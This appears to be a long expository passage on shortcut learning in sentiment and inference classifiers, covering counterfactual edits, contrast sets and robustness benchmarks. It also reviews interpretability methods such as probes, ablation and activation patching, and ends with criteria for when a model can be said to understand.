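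Larger pretrained models lost even less accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, repeated the experiment with the same reviews. RoBERTa-Large fell from 93.4 percent on the originals to 93.0 percent on the revisions, a difference of two reviews. XLNet-Large fell from 95.3 to 93.9 percent, and a larger version of BERT rose from 91.2 to 93.0 percent.

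That last result suggests that the revised reviews are easier in some ways. Editors often inserted "bad" to make a review negative and "great", "best" or "amazing" to make one positive. An SVM trained and tested on revised reviews scored 91.2 percent, 11 points more than one trained and tested on originals. So a model could misclassify some revised reviews because it relies on shortcuts, get others right because the editors' wording was blunt, and end up with the same score. Even so, the largest models must have responded to most of the edits, since a model that ignored them would have scored about 7 percent on the revisions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on labelled text always leads a classifier to rely on the wrong words.

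### Scoring the pair instead of the review

Separate accuracy figures for originals and revisions do not show how many pairs a model got completely right. With scores of 87.4 and 82.2 percent, BERT could have labelled both texts correctly in anywhere from 69.6 to 82.2 percent of pairs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed measuring this directly in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A contrast set is a test example and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. A model's contrast consistency is the share of these sets in which it labels every member correctly.

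They built contrast sets for ten datasets. For sentiment, they wrote one new revision of each of the 488 test reviews from the earlier experiment, so each set contains an original and its revision. Three researchers spent about 70 hours revising these and another 100 reviews. In one review, the viewer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end of the film. In the revision, the viewer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". Both versions mention the viewer's high hopes for the film, a bad newspaper review, and that the viewer sat through the whole film.

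Gardner and colleagues wanted experts to write the edits because they know best what a dataset is meant to test. The experts worked without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. This also distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, where someone looks for a change that alters the model's answer but not the correct answer.

BERT labelled 93.8 percent of the original reviews correctly and 84.2 percent of the revised ones, and its consistency was 77.8 percent. The researchers also tested themselves on at least 100 pairs they had not written. They scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the revisions, so the edits had not made the reviews noticeably harder for people.

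BERT was wrong on 6.2 percent of the originals and 15.8 percent of the revisions. If it never got both members of a pair wrong, 22 percent of the pairs would contain a mistake and its consistency would be 78 percent, almost exactly the reported figure. So in nearly every failed pair, BERT got one version right and the other wrong, which means it gave both the same label, since the correct labels are opposites. The edit may have changed the probability BERT gave to each label, but not by enough to change its answer.

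Sentiment was one of the easier cases. Consistency was 39.0 percent on questions that require arithmetic over a paragraph and 17.3 percent on a task about sentence structure. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the models differ and some sets have more members, which gives a model more chances to fail. Gardner and colleagues still conclude that models of the time captured fairly well what the IMDb dataset tests, though with room for improvement.

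### Why passing proves less than failing

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model does not follow the task's rules near a given example, but it cannot confirm that the model does. Any review can be edited in a great many small ways, and people can write and label only a few of these edits. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper bound on how well the model would do if somebody tested all of them.

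A model can also pass the test for a bad reason. A classifier that treated "wrong" as a good sign and "right" as a bad one would label the horror review and its revision correctly, and only the two versions with "love" would reveal the mistake. A more elaborate classifier might have learned how all four words combine and still fail when a reviewer writes "dreaded" and "mistaken". Some bad rule will fit all the edits, however many are added.

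Any test with a finite number of questions, including the ones we use on people, can be passed without understanding, but passing can still be good evidence of it. A rule based on the words "right" and "wrong" would correctly classify one pair of original and edited texts, but not hundreds of pairs in which different people reversed the sentiment in different ways. Each new kind of edit that a classifier handles rules out more of the simple shortcuts. The classifier must then either grasp how the words bear on the sentiment or have a large collection of narrower rules, and we may not be able to tell which from edits alone.

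### Training on both versions

Pairs can reveal a shortcut, and training on them might also remove it. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 reviews containing "horror" were negative. Adding a reversed copy of each gives 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews, so the word's weight becomes $\ln(1000/1000) = 0$. When Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM on both versions of each review, "horror" and "romantic" were no longer among its most important words.

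The scores on revised reviews rose too. The SVM trained on both versions labelled 83.7 percent of the originals and 87.3 percent of the revisions correctly, and BERT labelled 88.5 and 95.1 percent. These models had twice as many training texts, so the fair comparison is with models trained on 3,400 originals. With that training, the SVM scored 85.1 percent on originals and 54.3 percent on revisions, and BERT scored 90.2 and 86.1 percent. Training on pairs therefore lowered accuracy by one or two points on ordinary IMDb reviews, where the shortcuts work. For BERT, this drop disappeared when the researchers added the revisions to 19,000 originals instead of 1,707.

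But a classifier that has practised on edited film reviews ought to do well on more of them. A better test is whether it does well on text from elsewhere that nobody has edited. The table shows how many percentage points models trained on pairs gained or lost compared with models trained on the same number of originals:

| Model | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +15.7 | +9.3 | +12.1 |
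| SVM | +2.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | +16.8 | +13.4 | +8.2 |
| ELMo | −0.7 | +0.5 | +5.2 |
| BERT | +5.1 | +3.6 | +4.1 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. We would expect this if the pairs had shifted the models from shortcuts towards reasons, because words like "excellent" mean much the same in a review of a kitchen appliance as in a film review, whereas film genres are no use for classifying appliance reviews.

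Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a simple mathematical model to explain the gains. Let $x_1$ be the amount of praise in a review and $x_2$ its genre, and suppose that both are related to how well the film was made. The sentiment depends only on praise, so that $y = a x_1$ plus some noise. If a linear regression can measure the praise exactly, it gives genre no weight. But suppose that it measures praise with a random error of variance $s$. If we set the model's other variances and effects to 1, the weights become

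$$\text{praise: } \frac{3a}{3+2s} \qquad\qquad \text{genre: } \frac{sa}{3+2s}$$

With $s = 1$, praise gets a weight of $0.6a$ and genre $0.2a$. Genre doesn't affect the sentiment, but it carries some information about the praise that the regression failed to measure. Kaushik and colleagues compare this measurement error to a network's imperfect representation of a text after training on limited data. If the comparison holds, it may also explain why the larger pretrained models lost so little accuracy on revised reviews. They probably recognise praise better and so rely less on genre.

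When every review is paired with an edited copy of the opposite sentiment, genre is no longer correlated with praise, and the regression's weight on genre falls to zero however large the error in measuring praise. This also holds if the writer's feeling causes the words, as it may on IMDb, but then the regression would give genre some weight on ordinary reviews even if it measured praise perfectly.

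The researchers tested this idea by replacing words with random ones. An SVM trained on original reviews scored 87.8 percent on IMDb and 79.9 percent on Yelp. When they replaced the words people had marked as relevant, its accuracy fell by 11 percent on IMDb and 28.7 percent on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, accuracy fell by 10 percent on IMDb but rose by 1.5 percent on Yelp, so the unmarked words had helped only on IMDb, the source of the training data. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose words by attention, a measure of how strongly a network draws on each word. People's choices therefore seem to contain information that selection by attention missed. The researchers call their analysis speculative, and a model with two features leaves out most of what goes on in a review.

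### What the pairs may fail to teach

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found less benefit on a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. Their paper, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task. Models trained partly on revised pairs did no better on new data than models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs, and were sometimes less robust.

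In the first experiments by Kaushik and colleagues on this task, training mostly on revised sentence pairs made BERT less accurate on ordinary ones. It labelled 77.8 percent of the ordinary test pairs correctly after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but only 73.5 percent after training on 8,300 pairs that were mostly revised. The mostly revised set did help with other revised pairs, raising BERT's score from 44.6 to 64.6 percent on those in which an editor had changed the first sentence.

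Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The words that editors change are usually good evidence for the label, but so are some of the words they leave unchanged. Because an unchanged word occurs with both labels, training on pairs can teach the model to ignore it, as if it were a shortcut. Joshi and He also found that the pairs can strengthen shortcuts already in the data.

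For example, suppose a word-weighting model learns from the original horror review, which is positive, and the revision with "right", which is negative. "Horror" occurs in both, so it gets no weight, as intended. But "hate" also occurs in both and gets no weight either, although it is half the supporting reason. The model learns only that "wrong" is positive and "right" is negative. Other edits of the same review would correct this, but an editor who has to change as little as possible produces only one.

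Automatic editing can narrow the range further. Yang and colleagues' method uses lists of positive and negative words, and revises a positive review by replacing its positive words with negative ones. The horror review is positive but probably contains no word from the positive list, so the program would have nothing to replace. Still, adding the automatic revisions to the original training reviews raised RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on original test reviews from 93.4 to 94.1 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the human revisions. On test reviews that people had revised, training with the human revisions worked better, giving 96.7 percent accuracy compared with 94.3 for the automatic ones.

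A network could also learn to recognise edited reviews and treat them differently. In the experiments by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3 percent of the time. It might therefore learn that "horror" is a bad sign in an ordinary review and a good sign in an edited one. Such a model would do well on both test sets and keep its shortcut, but it should not do any better on unedited Amazon or Yelp reviews. BERT did do better on them, so recognising edits cannot fully explain BERT's results.

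The disagreement comes partly from looking at different models and tasks. Training on pairs of original and edited texts greatly improved word-weighting models and small networks on sentiment, because those models depended heavily on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found that the benefit tends to shrink as models grow. After training on human-edited pairs, XLNet-Large's accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews fell from 95.3 to 93.9 percent. Pairs can stop a classifier from relying on a particular wrong word, but whether it learns the reason instead depends on how varied the edits are and what the model could already do.

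### Later models and other kinds of edit

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested later models with a wider range of edits. They prompted GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change to existing test items, from misspellings to a change of dialect. For classification tasks, they paid people to check most kinds of edit and to relabel the edited texts where the right answer might have changed. One of their six tasks used SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences from the Stanford treebank, with about 100 edited sentences for each kind of change.

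They fine-tuned three older models, including BERT, and gave five newer ones the task in a prompt without examples. Their measure, which they call unrobustness, is the share of sentences for which a model was right before the edit and wrong after it, or the other way round:

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model labels the original sentence correctly and 0 if it does not, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited sentence. A model that goes from wrong to right also counts as unstable, because its answer may have depended on the wording. These are some of the results for sentiment, in percent:

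| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Added opinion word or phrase | 19.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Active to passive | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Singaporean English | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Synonym, idiom or similar replacement | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Misspelling | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 17 changes | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

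GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer, were fairly stable under most changes, with the clear exception of negation. Under negation, GPT-5 was unstable on 16 of 96 sentences and BERT on 22. With so few sentences, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these rates are 10.5 to 25.4 percent for GPT-5 and 15.6 to 32.3 percent for BERT.

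The right label for a negated sentence is often unclear, so these models may handle negation less badly than they first appear to. The edits, which included words such as "seldom" and double negatives such as "not unafraid", changed the label in only about half of the sentences. In their instructions to labellers, the researchers described the sentiment of "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as "a bit vague" and advised calling it negative, but someone could say the same of a film they quite liked. Labellers could reject a sentence as neutral, and the researchers dropped those cases, but some of the remaining labels are probably debatable.

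This explanation also fits what happened when Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 what kind of change had been made to each text. If the model had overlooked the negation, this information should have helped, but its robustness to negation on the sentiment task did not change. Perhaps GPT-5 detected the negation but interpreted it differently from the labellers. A human score on the same sentences, like the one Gardner and colleagues collected for IMDb, would help settle this.

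Adding opinion words may be the more telling test. The edit inserts a word or phrase that expresses an attitude, such as "coldly", into a sentence that already has a sentiment. This would easily mislead a classifier that adds up pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-5 was unstable on 11 of 100 such sentences and DeepSeek R1 on 10, compared with 19 for BERT. Although the newer models did better, their errors suggest that individual sentiment words can still sway them when the sentiment of the whole sentence should stay the same.

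FLUKE covers only English, and GPT-4o both wrote the edits and was tested on them. The researchers found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o could produce a kind of edit and how stable it was under that edit, which makes an unfair advantage less likely. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show the limit of what language models can do. The older revised IMDb reviews are also a risky test for newer models, which may have seen them in training because they have been public for years.

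### Letting a model look for the shortcuts

In all these tests, a person had to decide what to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated that step. It gave GPT-4o batches of training texts without their labels and asked for surface patterns that might correlate with a label but have no logical connection to it. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the text contains a word from a list.

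The system then ran the code on 5,000 training examples and kept up to ten patterns that clearly went with a label, both in one part of the data and in a part held back for checking. This shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a classifier used it, GPT-4o rewrote texts so that the pattern disappeared but the right label stayed the same. The code checked that the pattern had gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. Finally, the system measured the average change in the probability that the classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern:

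$$\overline{\Delta p} = \text{average of } \big[\,p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})\,\big]$$

Unlike most contrast sets, UNMASK tests for invariance. It counts a shortcut as confirmed if the probability falls by more than three percentage points and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The system confirmed nine of its ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8. The patterns evidently affected BERT's predictions, because its accuracy rose from about 52 to 65 percent when Ravuru and Srivastava used them to adjust its training. They measured this on a test where sentences share words whether or not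 one implies the other.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, was the only one the system did not confirm for either model. Removing it lowered the probability by about 7 points, but the system had only 27 usable edits, too few to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the pattern, but it shows why a correlation in the data is not enough to establish what a model uses.

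For sentiment, the system found ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDb but confirmed none of them. It had enough examples to test five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns on BERT, and the average changes were well under one point. This is only weak evidence in BERT's favour, because all the patterns were sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "terrible" or "superb" and "excellent". Removing "superb" from a review while keeping it positive usually means praising the film in other words, so almost any decent classifier would give the same answer afterwards, even one that only counts pleasant words.

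Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, since sentiment words are what the task measures, and it is a reasonable check that the procedure can return nothing. But they go too far in claiming that it also confirms that sentiment models do not rely on surface patterns, because the system never tested "horror", "script" or "minutes". It may have missed them partly because it ranks patterns higher when they are strongly linked to a label. It measures the link by an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of horror reviews and half of the others were negative, the ratio for "horror" would be 2.3, whereas all ten patterns that the system chose for IMDb had ratios above 4.

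The system also cannot identify which patterns are shortcuts, so someone who knows the task has to sort them. On a third task, spotting toxic online comments, it confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. Several of these were mentions of racial or religious groups, which do not make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which are a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic.

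A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 edits and found that 94 had kept the right label and 98 had removed the pattern. An edit may also change other things about the text, and when several patterns occurred together, the system usually removed them all at once, so the measured effects are likely to overstate what each pattern does alone. The method can't test patterns that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a writer's tone. But a researcher could add "horror" to the list by hand, replace it with another genre in a few hundred reviews, and check whether the probabilities change.

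## What is found inside the model

A classifier with a general mechanism for reading reviews could react to edits in the same way as one with a large collection of narrow rules. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what the model computes between receiving the text and producing the label. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but can't tell from the numbers alone what they represent.

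### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information out of a model's activations. To look for sentiment, researchers run a few thousand labelled reviews through the model, save the activations $h$ from one layer, and train the probe on those, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

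$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ also define a direction. Moving the activations along it makes the review look more positive to the probe.

If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer contains information about their sentiment. But later layers may not use that information, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The probe may also have found something that merely goes with sentiment, such as the film's genre. A complicated probe may even compute the answer itself, or fit noise. To check for this last problem, researchers can train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 90 percent on sentiment and 55 percent on random labels, only the 35-point difference counts in its favour. This check doesn't show whether the probe found sentiment or something that goes with it, or whether the model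 uses the information.

Classifiers probably often contain information they don't use. BERT was pretrained to fill in hidden words, and a film's genre, such as horror, helps predict them. So a probe might well find the genre inside a sentiment classifier whose labels don't depend on it.

### Changing the activations

An intervention on activations tests for use directly, by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes. One way is to remove a direction:

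$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In an example with only two activations, where $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $\tilde{h} = (1, -1)$. The weighted sum $w \cdot \tilde{h}$ is then zero, as it would be for any other text, so this probe can no longer tell reviews apart. If the model's own accuracy drops much further than when researchers remove a random direction, the model was probably using what they removed. If its accuracy stays the same, the result is less clear, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

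Another method is patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Researchers could run a model on the horror review and on the version that ends "and I was right", then copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from negative to positive, the copied part contains something the model uses. Researchers can also use steering, which adds a direction to the activations to see whether the output shifts. All of these methods can have side effects, because a direction may carry several kinds of information and a large change may produce activations that no real text would.

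### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the text of more than 80 million Amazon reviews. They gave it no sentiment labels, but one of its neurons, a single number in its activations, predicted sentiment very well. The network seemed to have learned the concept of sentiment and stored it in one place.

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training simple classifiers on different parts of the network's activations. These are their accuracies on two familiar datasets:

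| Activations used | Stanford treebank | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron classifies remarkably well alone, but removing it from the full set of neurons barely lowers accuracy. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the treebank, each with 100 neurons chosen at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. A hundred neurons have an advantage over one, but the random groups should have done much worse if the sentiment neuron had held most of the network's information about sentiment. Because they trained a new classifier each time, the results show where the network holds information about sentiment, but not what the network itself used to predict text.

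The information was also rather fragile. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every treebank test sentence reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all neurons from 91.8 to 52.2 percent. A person might read "Wonderful" after a scathing review as sarcasm. A classifier that averaged the activations over the whole text, instead of using their final values, still scored 89.1 percent.

### From a neuron to a direction

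If many neurons share the information, it makes more sense to look for a direction, which can combine all of them. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with short artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." In the simplest of their five methods, they averaged the activations at the positive adjectives, did the same for the negative ones, and subtracted:

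$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}$$

The five methods produced largely similar directions. In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, any two of these directions had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 to any of them.

The direction reflects a word's context as well as its usual tone. In "You never fail", the activations at "fail" start on the negative side and move to the positive side in later layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation, and 78 to 100 percent switched sides, depending on the method.

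To test whether models use the direction, they made 460 pairs of treebank phrases with opposite sentiments. They copied only the position along the direction from one phrase to the other, in a single layer of a model called Pythia. With their most powerful method, which trains the direction to change the model's answers, this reversed the answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. The directions from the other four methods reversed only 12 to 17 percent.

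They used the same powerful method to find the direction for their removal experiment. For this they took a larger version of Pythia and kept only treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so that its accuracy started at 100 percent. When they removed the direction at every token and in every layer, accuracy fell to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost was

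$$\frac{100-62}{100-50} = 76\%$$

Removing random directions made less than one percent difference. The model evidently relied heavily on this one direction, though the remaining 24 percent must have come from something else.

### What a comma can hold

Tigges and colleagues then removed the direction only at the commas. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, or 36 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have stored information from the surrounding words at the comma and used it from there. They call this summarisation.

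It also showed up in short stories where one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them felt excited or nervous. Swapping the activations at the phrases about parties reduced the gap between the scores for the two words by 38 percent, and swapping only those at the commas after the phrases reduced it by 37 percent. In a version with full stops, the researchers added unrelated text after each phrase. With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered about 15 percent more than the phrases.

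In the horror review, a model that works like this could store a summary of "I expected to hate this horror film" at the comma and combine it with "I was wrong", which is roughly what a reader does. This counts against the idea that such models only add up the tone of separate words at the end. But the summary's position along the sentiment direction is a single number, which can hardly distinguish a writer who expected to hate the film from one who mildly disliked it. The other activations at the comma may record that this was only an expectation, but we can't find out whether they do from an experiment on the sentiment direction.

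### The direction in newer models

In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), removing a single direction had very different effects on three newer models. Radwan found the direction without sentiment labels, by averaging the activations for about 50 short passages in each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral) and choosing the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing it everywhere lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 87.6 to 50.5 percent in Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell from 84.4 to 68.6 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, and only from 88.0 to 82.5 percent in Llama-3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

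However, random directions may be too easy a comparison, because they usually carry little of a model's activity and removing one changes little. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, therefore adjusted each removal so that it changed the activations by about as much as a random removal did. They studied two small Qwen2.5 models and eight directions, one for each of eight emotions. A probe that used only these directions predicted the sentiment of tweets with 88.7 percent accuracy in one model and 90.7 percent in the other. But removing them lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing the same number of random directions. On SST-2 the extra loss was under 0.7 points in both models and could have been due to chance.

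These results don't necessarily conflict. Radwan removed the direction completely and in every layer. Khan and colleagues changed one layer, and to match the random removals they may often have removed only part of the emotional information. A model could easily make up for such a small loss. Still, their study illustrates why a probe is not enough, because reducing information that predicted sentiment about 90 percent of the time made very little difference.

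### Opinion or tone

A sentiment direction could represent the reviewer's opinion of the film, or only how pleasant the words are. In the artificial reviews that Tigges and colleagues used, the two always match. Radwan's passages describe emotional situations, such as the sun coming out after a long day, and mostly contain no opinion of any product. A direction found from these passages still matters greatly for film reviews, which suggests that it has a lot to do with general pleasantness. The negation results suggest that context can also affect it to some extent.

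Existing tests separate sentiment from other properties of a text. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), for instance, compares good and bad news on matching subjects to check that a model responds to more than the topic. But good news tends to contain more pleasant words than bad news, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model is responding to tone.

The four versions of the horror review could help to answer it. Suppose that "hate" has a tone of −2, "love" +2, "wrong" −1 and "right" +1. We could then measure the position along the direction at the final full stop of each version, and compare it with what each hypothesis predicts:

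| Version | Opinion | If the direction adds up tone | If it represents opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate, wrong | positive | −3 | +2 |
| love, right | positive | +3 | +2 |
| hate, right | negative | −1 | −2 |
| love, wrong | negative | +1 | −2 |

Adding the scores of the two positive versions and subtracting those of the two negative ones gives a single measure. It is 0 if the direction adds up the tone of the words and 8 if it represents opinion. The 0 doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the four words, since each word occurs once in a positive version and once in a negative one. A result in between would suggest a mixture. The result might also differ between layers, with tone in the early ones and opinion in the later ones.

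Patching could then show which of the two the model uses. Researchers could take the position along the direction for "I expected to love this horror film, and I was wrong" and copy it into the original review. If the direction represents opinion, this should push the model towards "negative". If it adds up tone, this should push the model towards "positive", because "love" is more pleasant than "hate". Researchers would need to repeat the test with several hundred sentences about different products and with different ways of reversing an expectation, since a model might treat this sentence differently from others.

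### When the last layer is to blame

A fine-tuned classifier has two parts. The encoder, usually a pretrained model, turns the text into activations, and a small classifying layer turns those into a label. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delbari and Pilehvar, 2025) argues that failures on hard test sets often come from the classifying layer, while the encoder has the necessary knowledge.

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it on sentence pairs that involve numerical reasoning and on HANS, a test in which the second sentence reuses words from the first whether or not the first implies it. Then they left the encoder as it was and fitted a new linear boundary between the right answers, using labelled examples from the hard tests. As a check, they did the same with shuffled labels:

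| Test | BERT's own classifying layer | New boundary | New boundary, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |

Suppose, for example, that the encoder gives each pair a score, and that in the ordinary training pairs a score above 5 nearly always means "implies". Suppose also that HANS pairs score 9 when the first sentence implies the second and 7 when it doesn't. The classifying layer then labels every HANS pair "implies", although a boundary at 8 would get them all right.

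The explanation also fits the varying results of repeated training runs. Two BERT models that differed only in their random starting point scored 67.6 and 52.8 percent on HANS. With new boundaries, they scored 95.5 and 95.0 percent. The encoders seem to have learned much the same thing, and the classifying layers happened to put their boundaries in different places.

Fitting the new boundary requires labelled examples from the hard test, which is the method's weak point. HANS consists of artificial sentences that follow a limited number of patterns, so the boundary may capture which patterns go with which label rather than whether one sentence implies another. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would fit the boundary on some patterns and try it on others. The method was also less successful on PAWS, a hard test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where a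 new boundary reached only 61.4 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for shuffled labels.

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, reached a less favourable conclusion about BERT. They fine-tuned a larger version on up to 16,000 sentence pairs, far fewer than the 392,000 that Delbari and Pilehvar used. A probe trained with labels was right on 72 percent of HANS items and 86 percent of ordinary ones. A second probe, which needs no labels, searches for a direction that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial, since only one can be true. It did little better than chance on HANS, even in models where it was right on about 70 percent of ordinary pairs. The gap between HANS and ordinary pairs was largest in the last five of the model's 24 layers, so the shortcut had affected the encoder, not only the classifying layer.

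Both studies suggest that "does the classifier understand?" is really two questions: whether the encoder represents the difference between right and wrong answers, and whether the classifying layer uses it. A low score on a hard test is not enough to answer either. The distinction hardly helps someone who relies on the labels, because they are still wrong. It matters more to the strong claim that such models cannot learn reasons, since an encoder that represents the relevant difference has learned something in training that isn't apparent from the labels. But the model clearly doesn't use this information, so anyone who thinks that understanding requires acting on a reason will say that the classifier as a whole doesn't understand the hard cases.

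### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann base their warning about the word "understanding" on findings like these, which suggest that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes on a table for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but they return a single verdict together.

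A correct answer may come from a bad mechanism. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They planted actors' names in about 0.3 percent of the reviews, so that one name always came with a positive label and another with a negative one. The classifier was right about 77 percent of the time on reviews with their original names. On positive reviews, replacing the original name with the "negative" actor's name lowered its accuracy from 84 percent to 54 percent.

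To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on positive reviews with that name and with a neutral name of the same length, and swapped the activations of one component at a time. A few attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, caused most of the difference. They detected the name and pushed the answer towards "negative" regardless of the rest of the review. Copying their activations into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57 percent of the drop in accuracy, so these heads were an important part of the shortcut, though probably not all of it.

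A model that gives wrong answers may still contain a good mechanism. Researchers trained a small model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. On unusual routes it made moves that would require impossible streets, and they concluded that it had not learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's activations. The model made mistakes because it lost track of where the taxi was, especially on long trips and forced detours.

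A crude rule can be part of a good method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither would be much use alone, but together they give 95. So finding a rule of thumb inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. Finding that a known good mechanism is inactive doesn't show this either, since another may be doing the same job. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a certain task, they found several sets with little overlap.

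### The conditions for understanding

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from sound circuitry. By this they mean parts of the model that represent what matters in the domain and how those things depend on each other, accurately enough to give reliable answers over some range of cases. The circuitry has to meet these conditions:

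- It is present somewhere in the model.
- The case at hand activates it.
- It is applied to the case correctly, unlike the taxi model's map.
- It controls the output, and other mechanisms don't overrule it.

To understand the horror review, the model would need a mechanism that represents the expectation and its reversal, responds to this sentence, connects "wrong" with the right expectation, and determines the label. If BERT's encoder distinguishes the pairs in HANS but its classifying layer doesn't use the difference, the model fails the last condition. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the model contains something useful but doesn't understand those cases.

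Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in her upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked it which other symptom to ask about, and its top answer was visual disturbances. This was sensible because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. But the model might only have learned that the words for these symptoms often occur together.

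To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with units that are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. They calculated how strongly each unit contributed to later ones and kept the connections that mattered most. The symptoms in the prompt activated units for preeclampsia and for a rival diagnosis, bile duct disorders. The preeclampsia units then activated units for visual disturbances. So the model had used the diagnosis as an intermediate step, although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia units, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom that fits the rival diagnosis.

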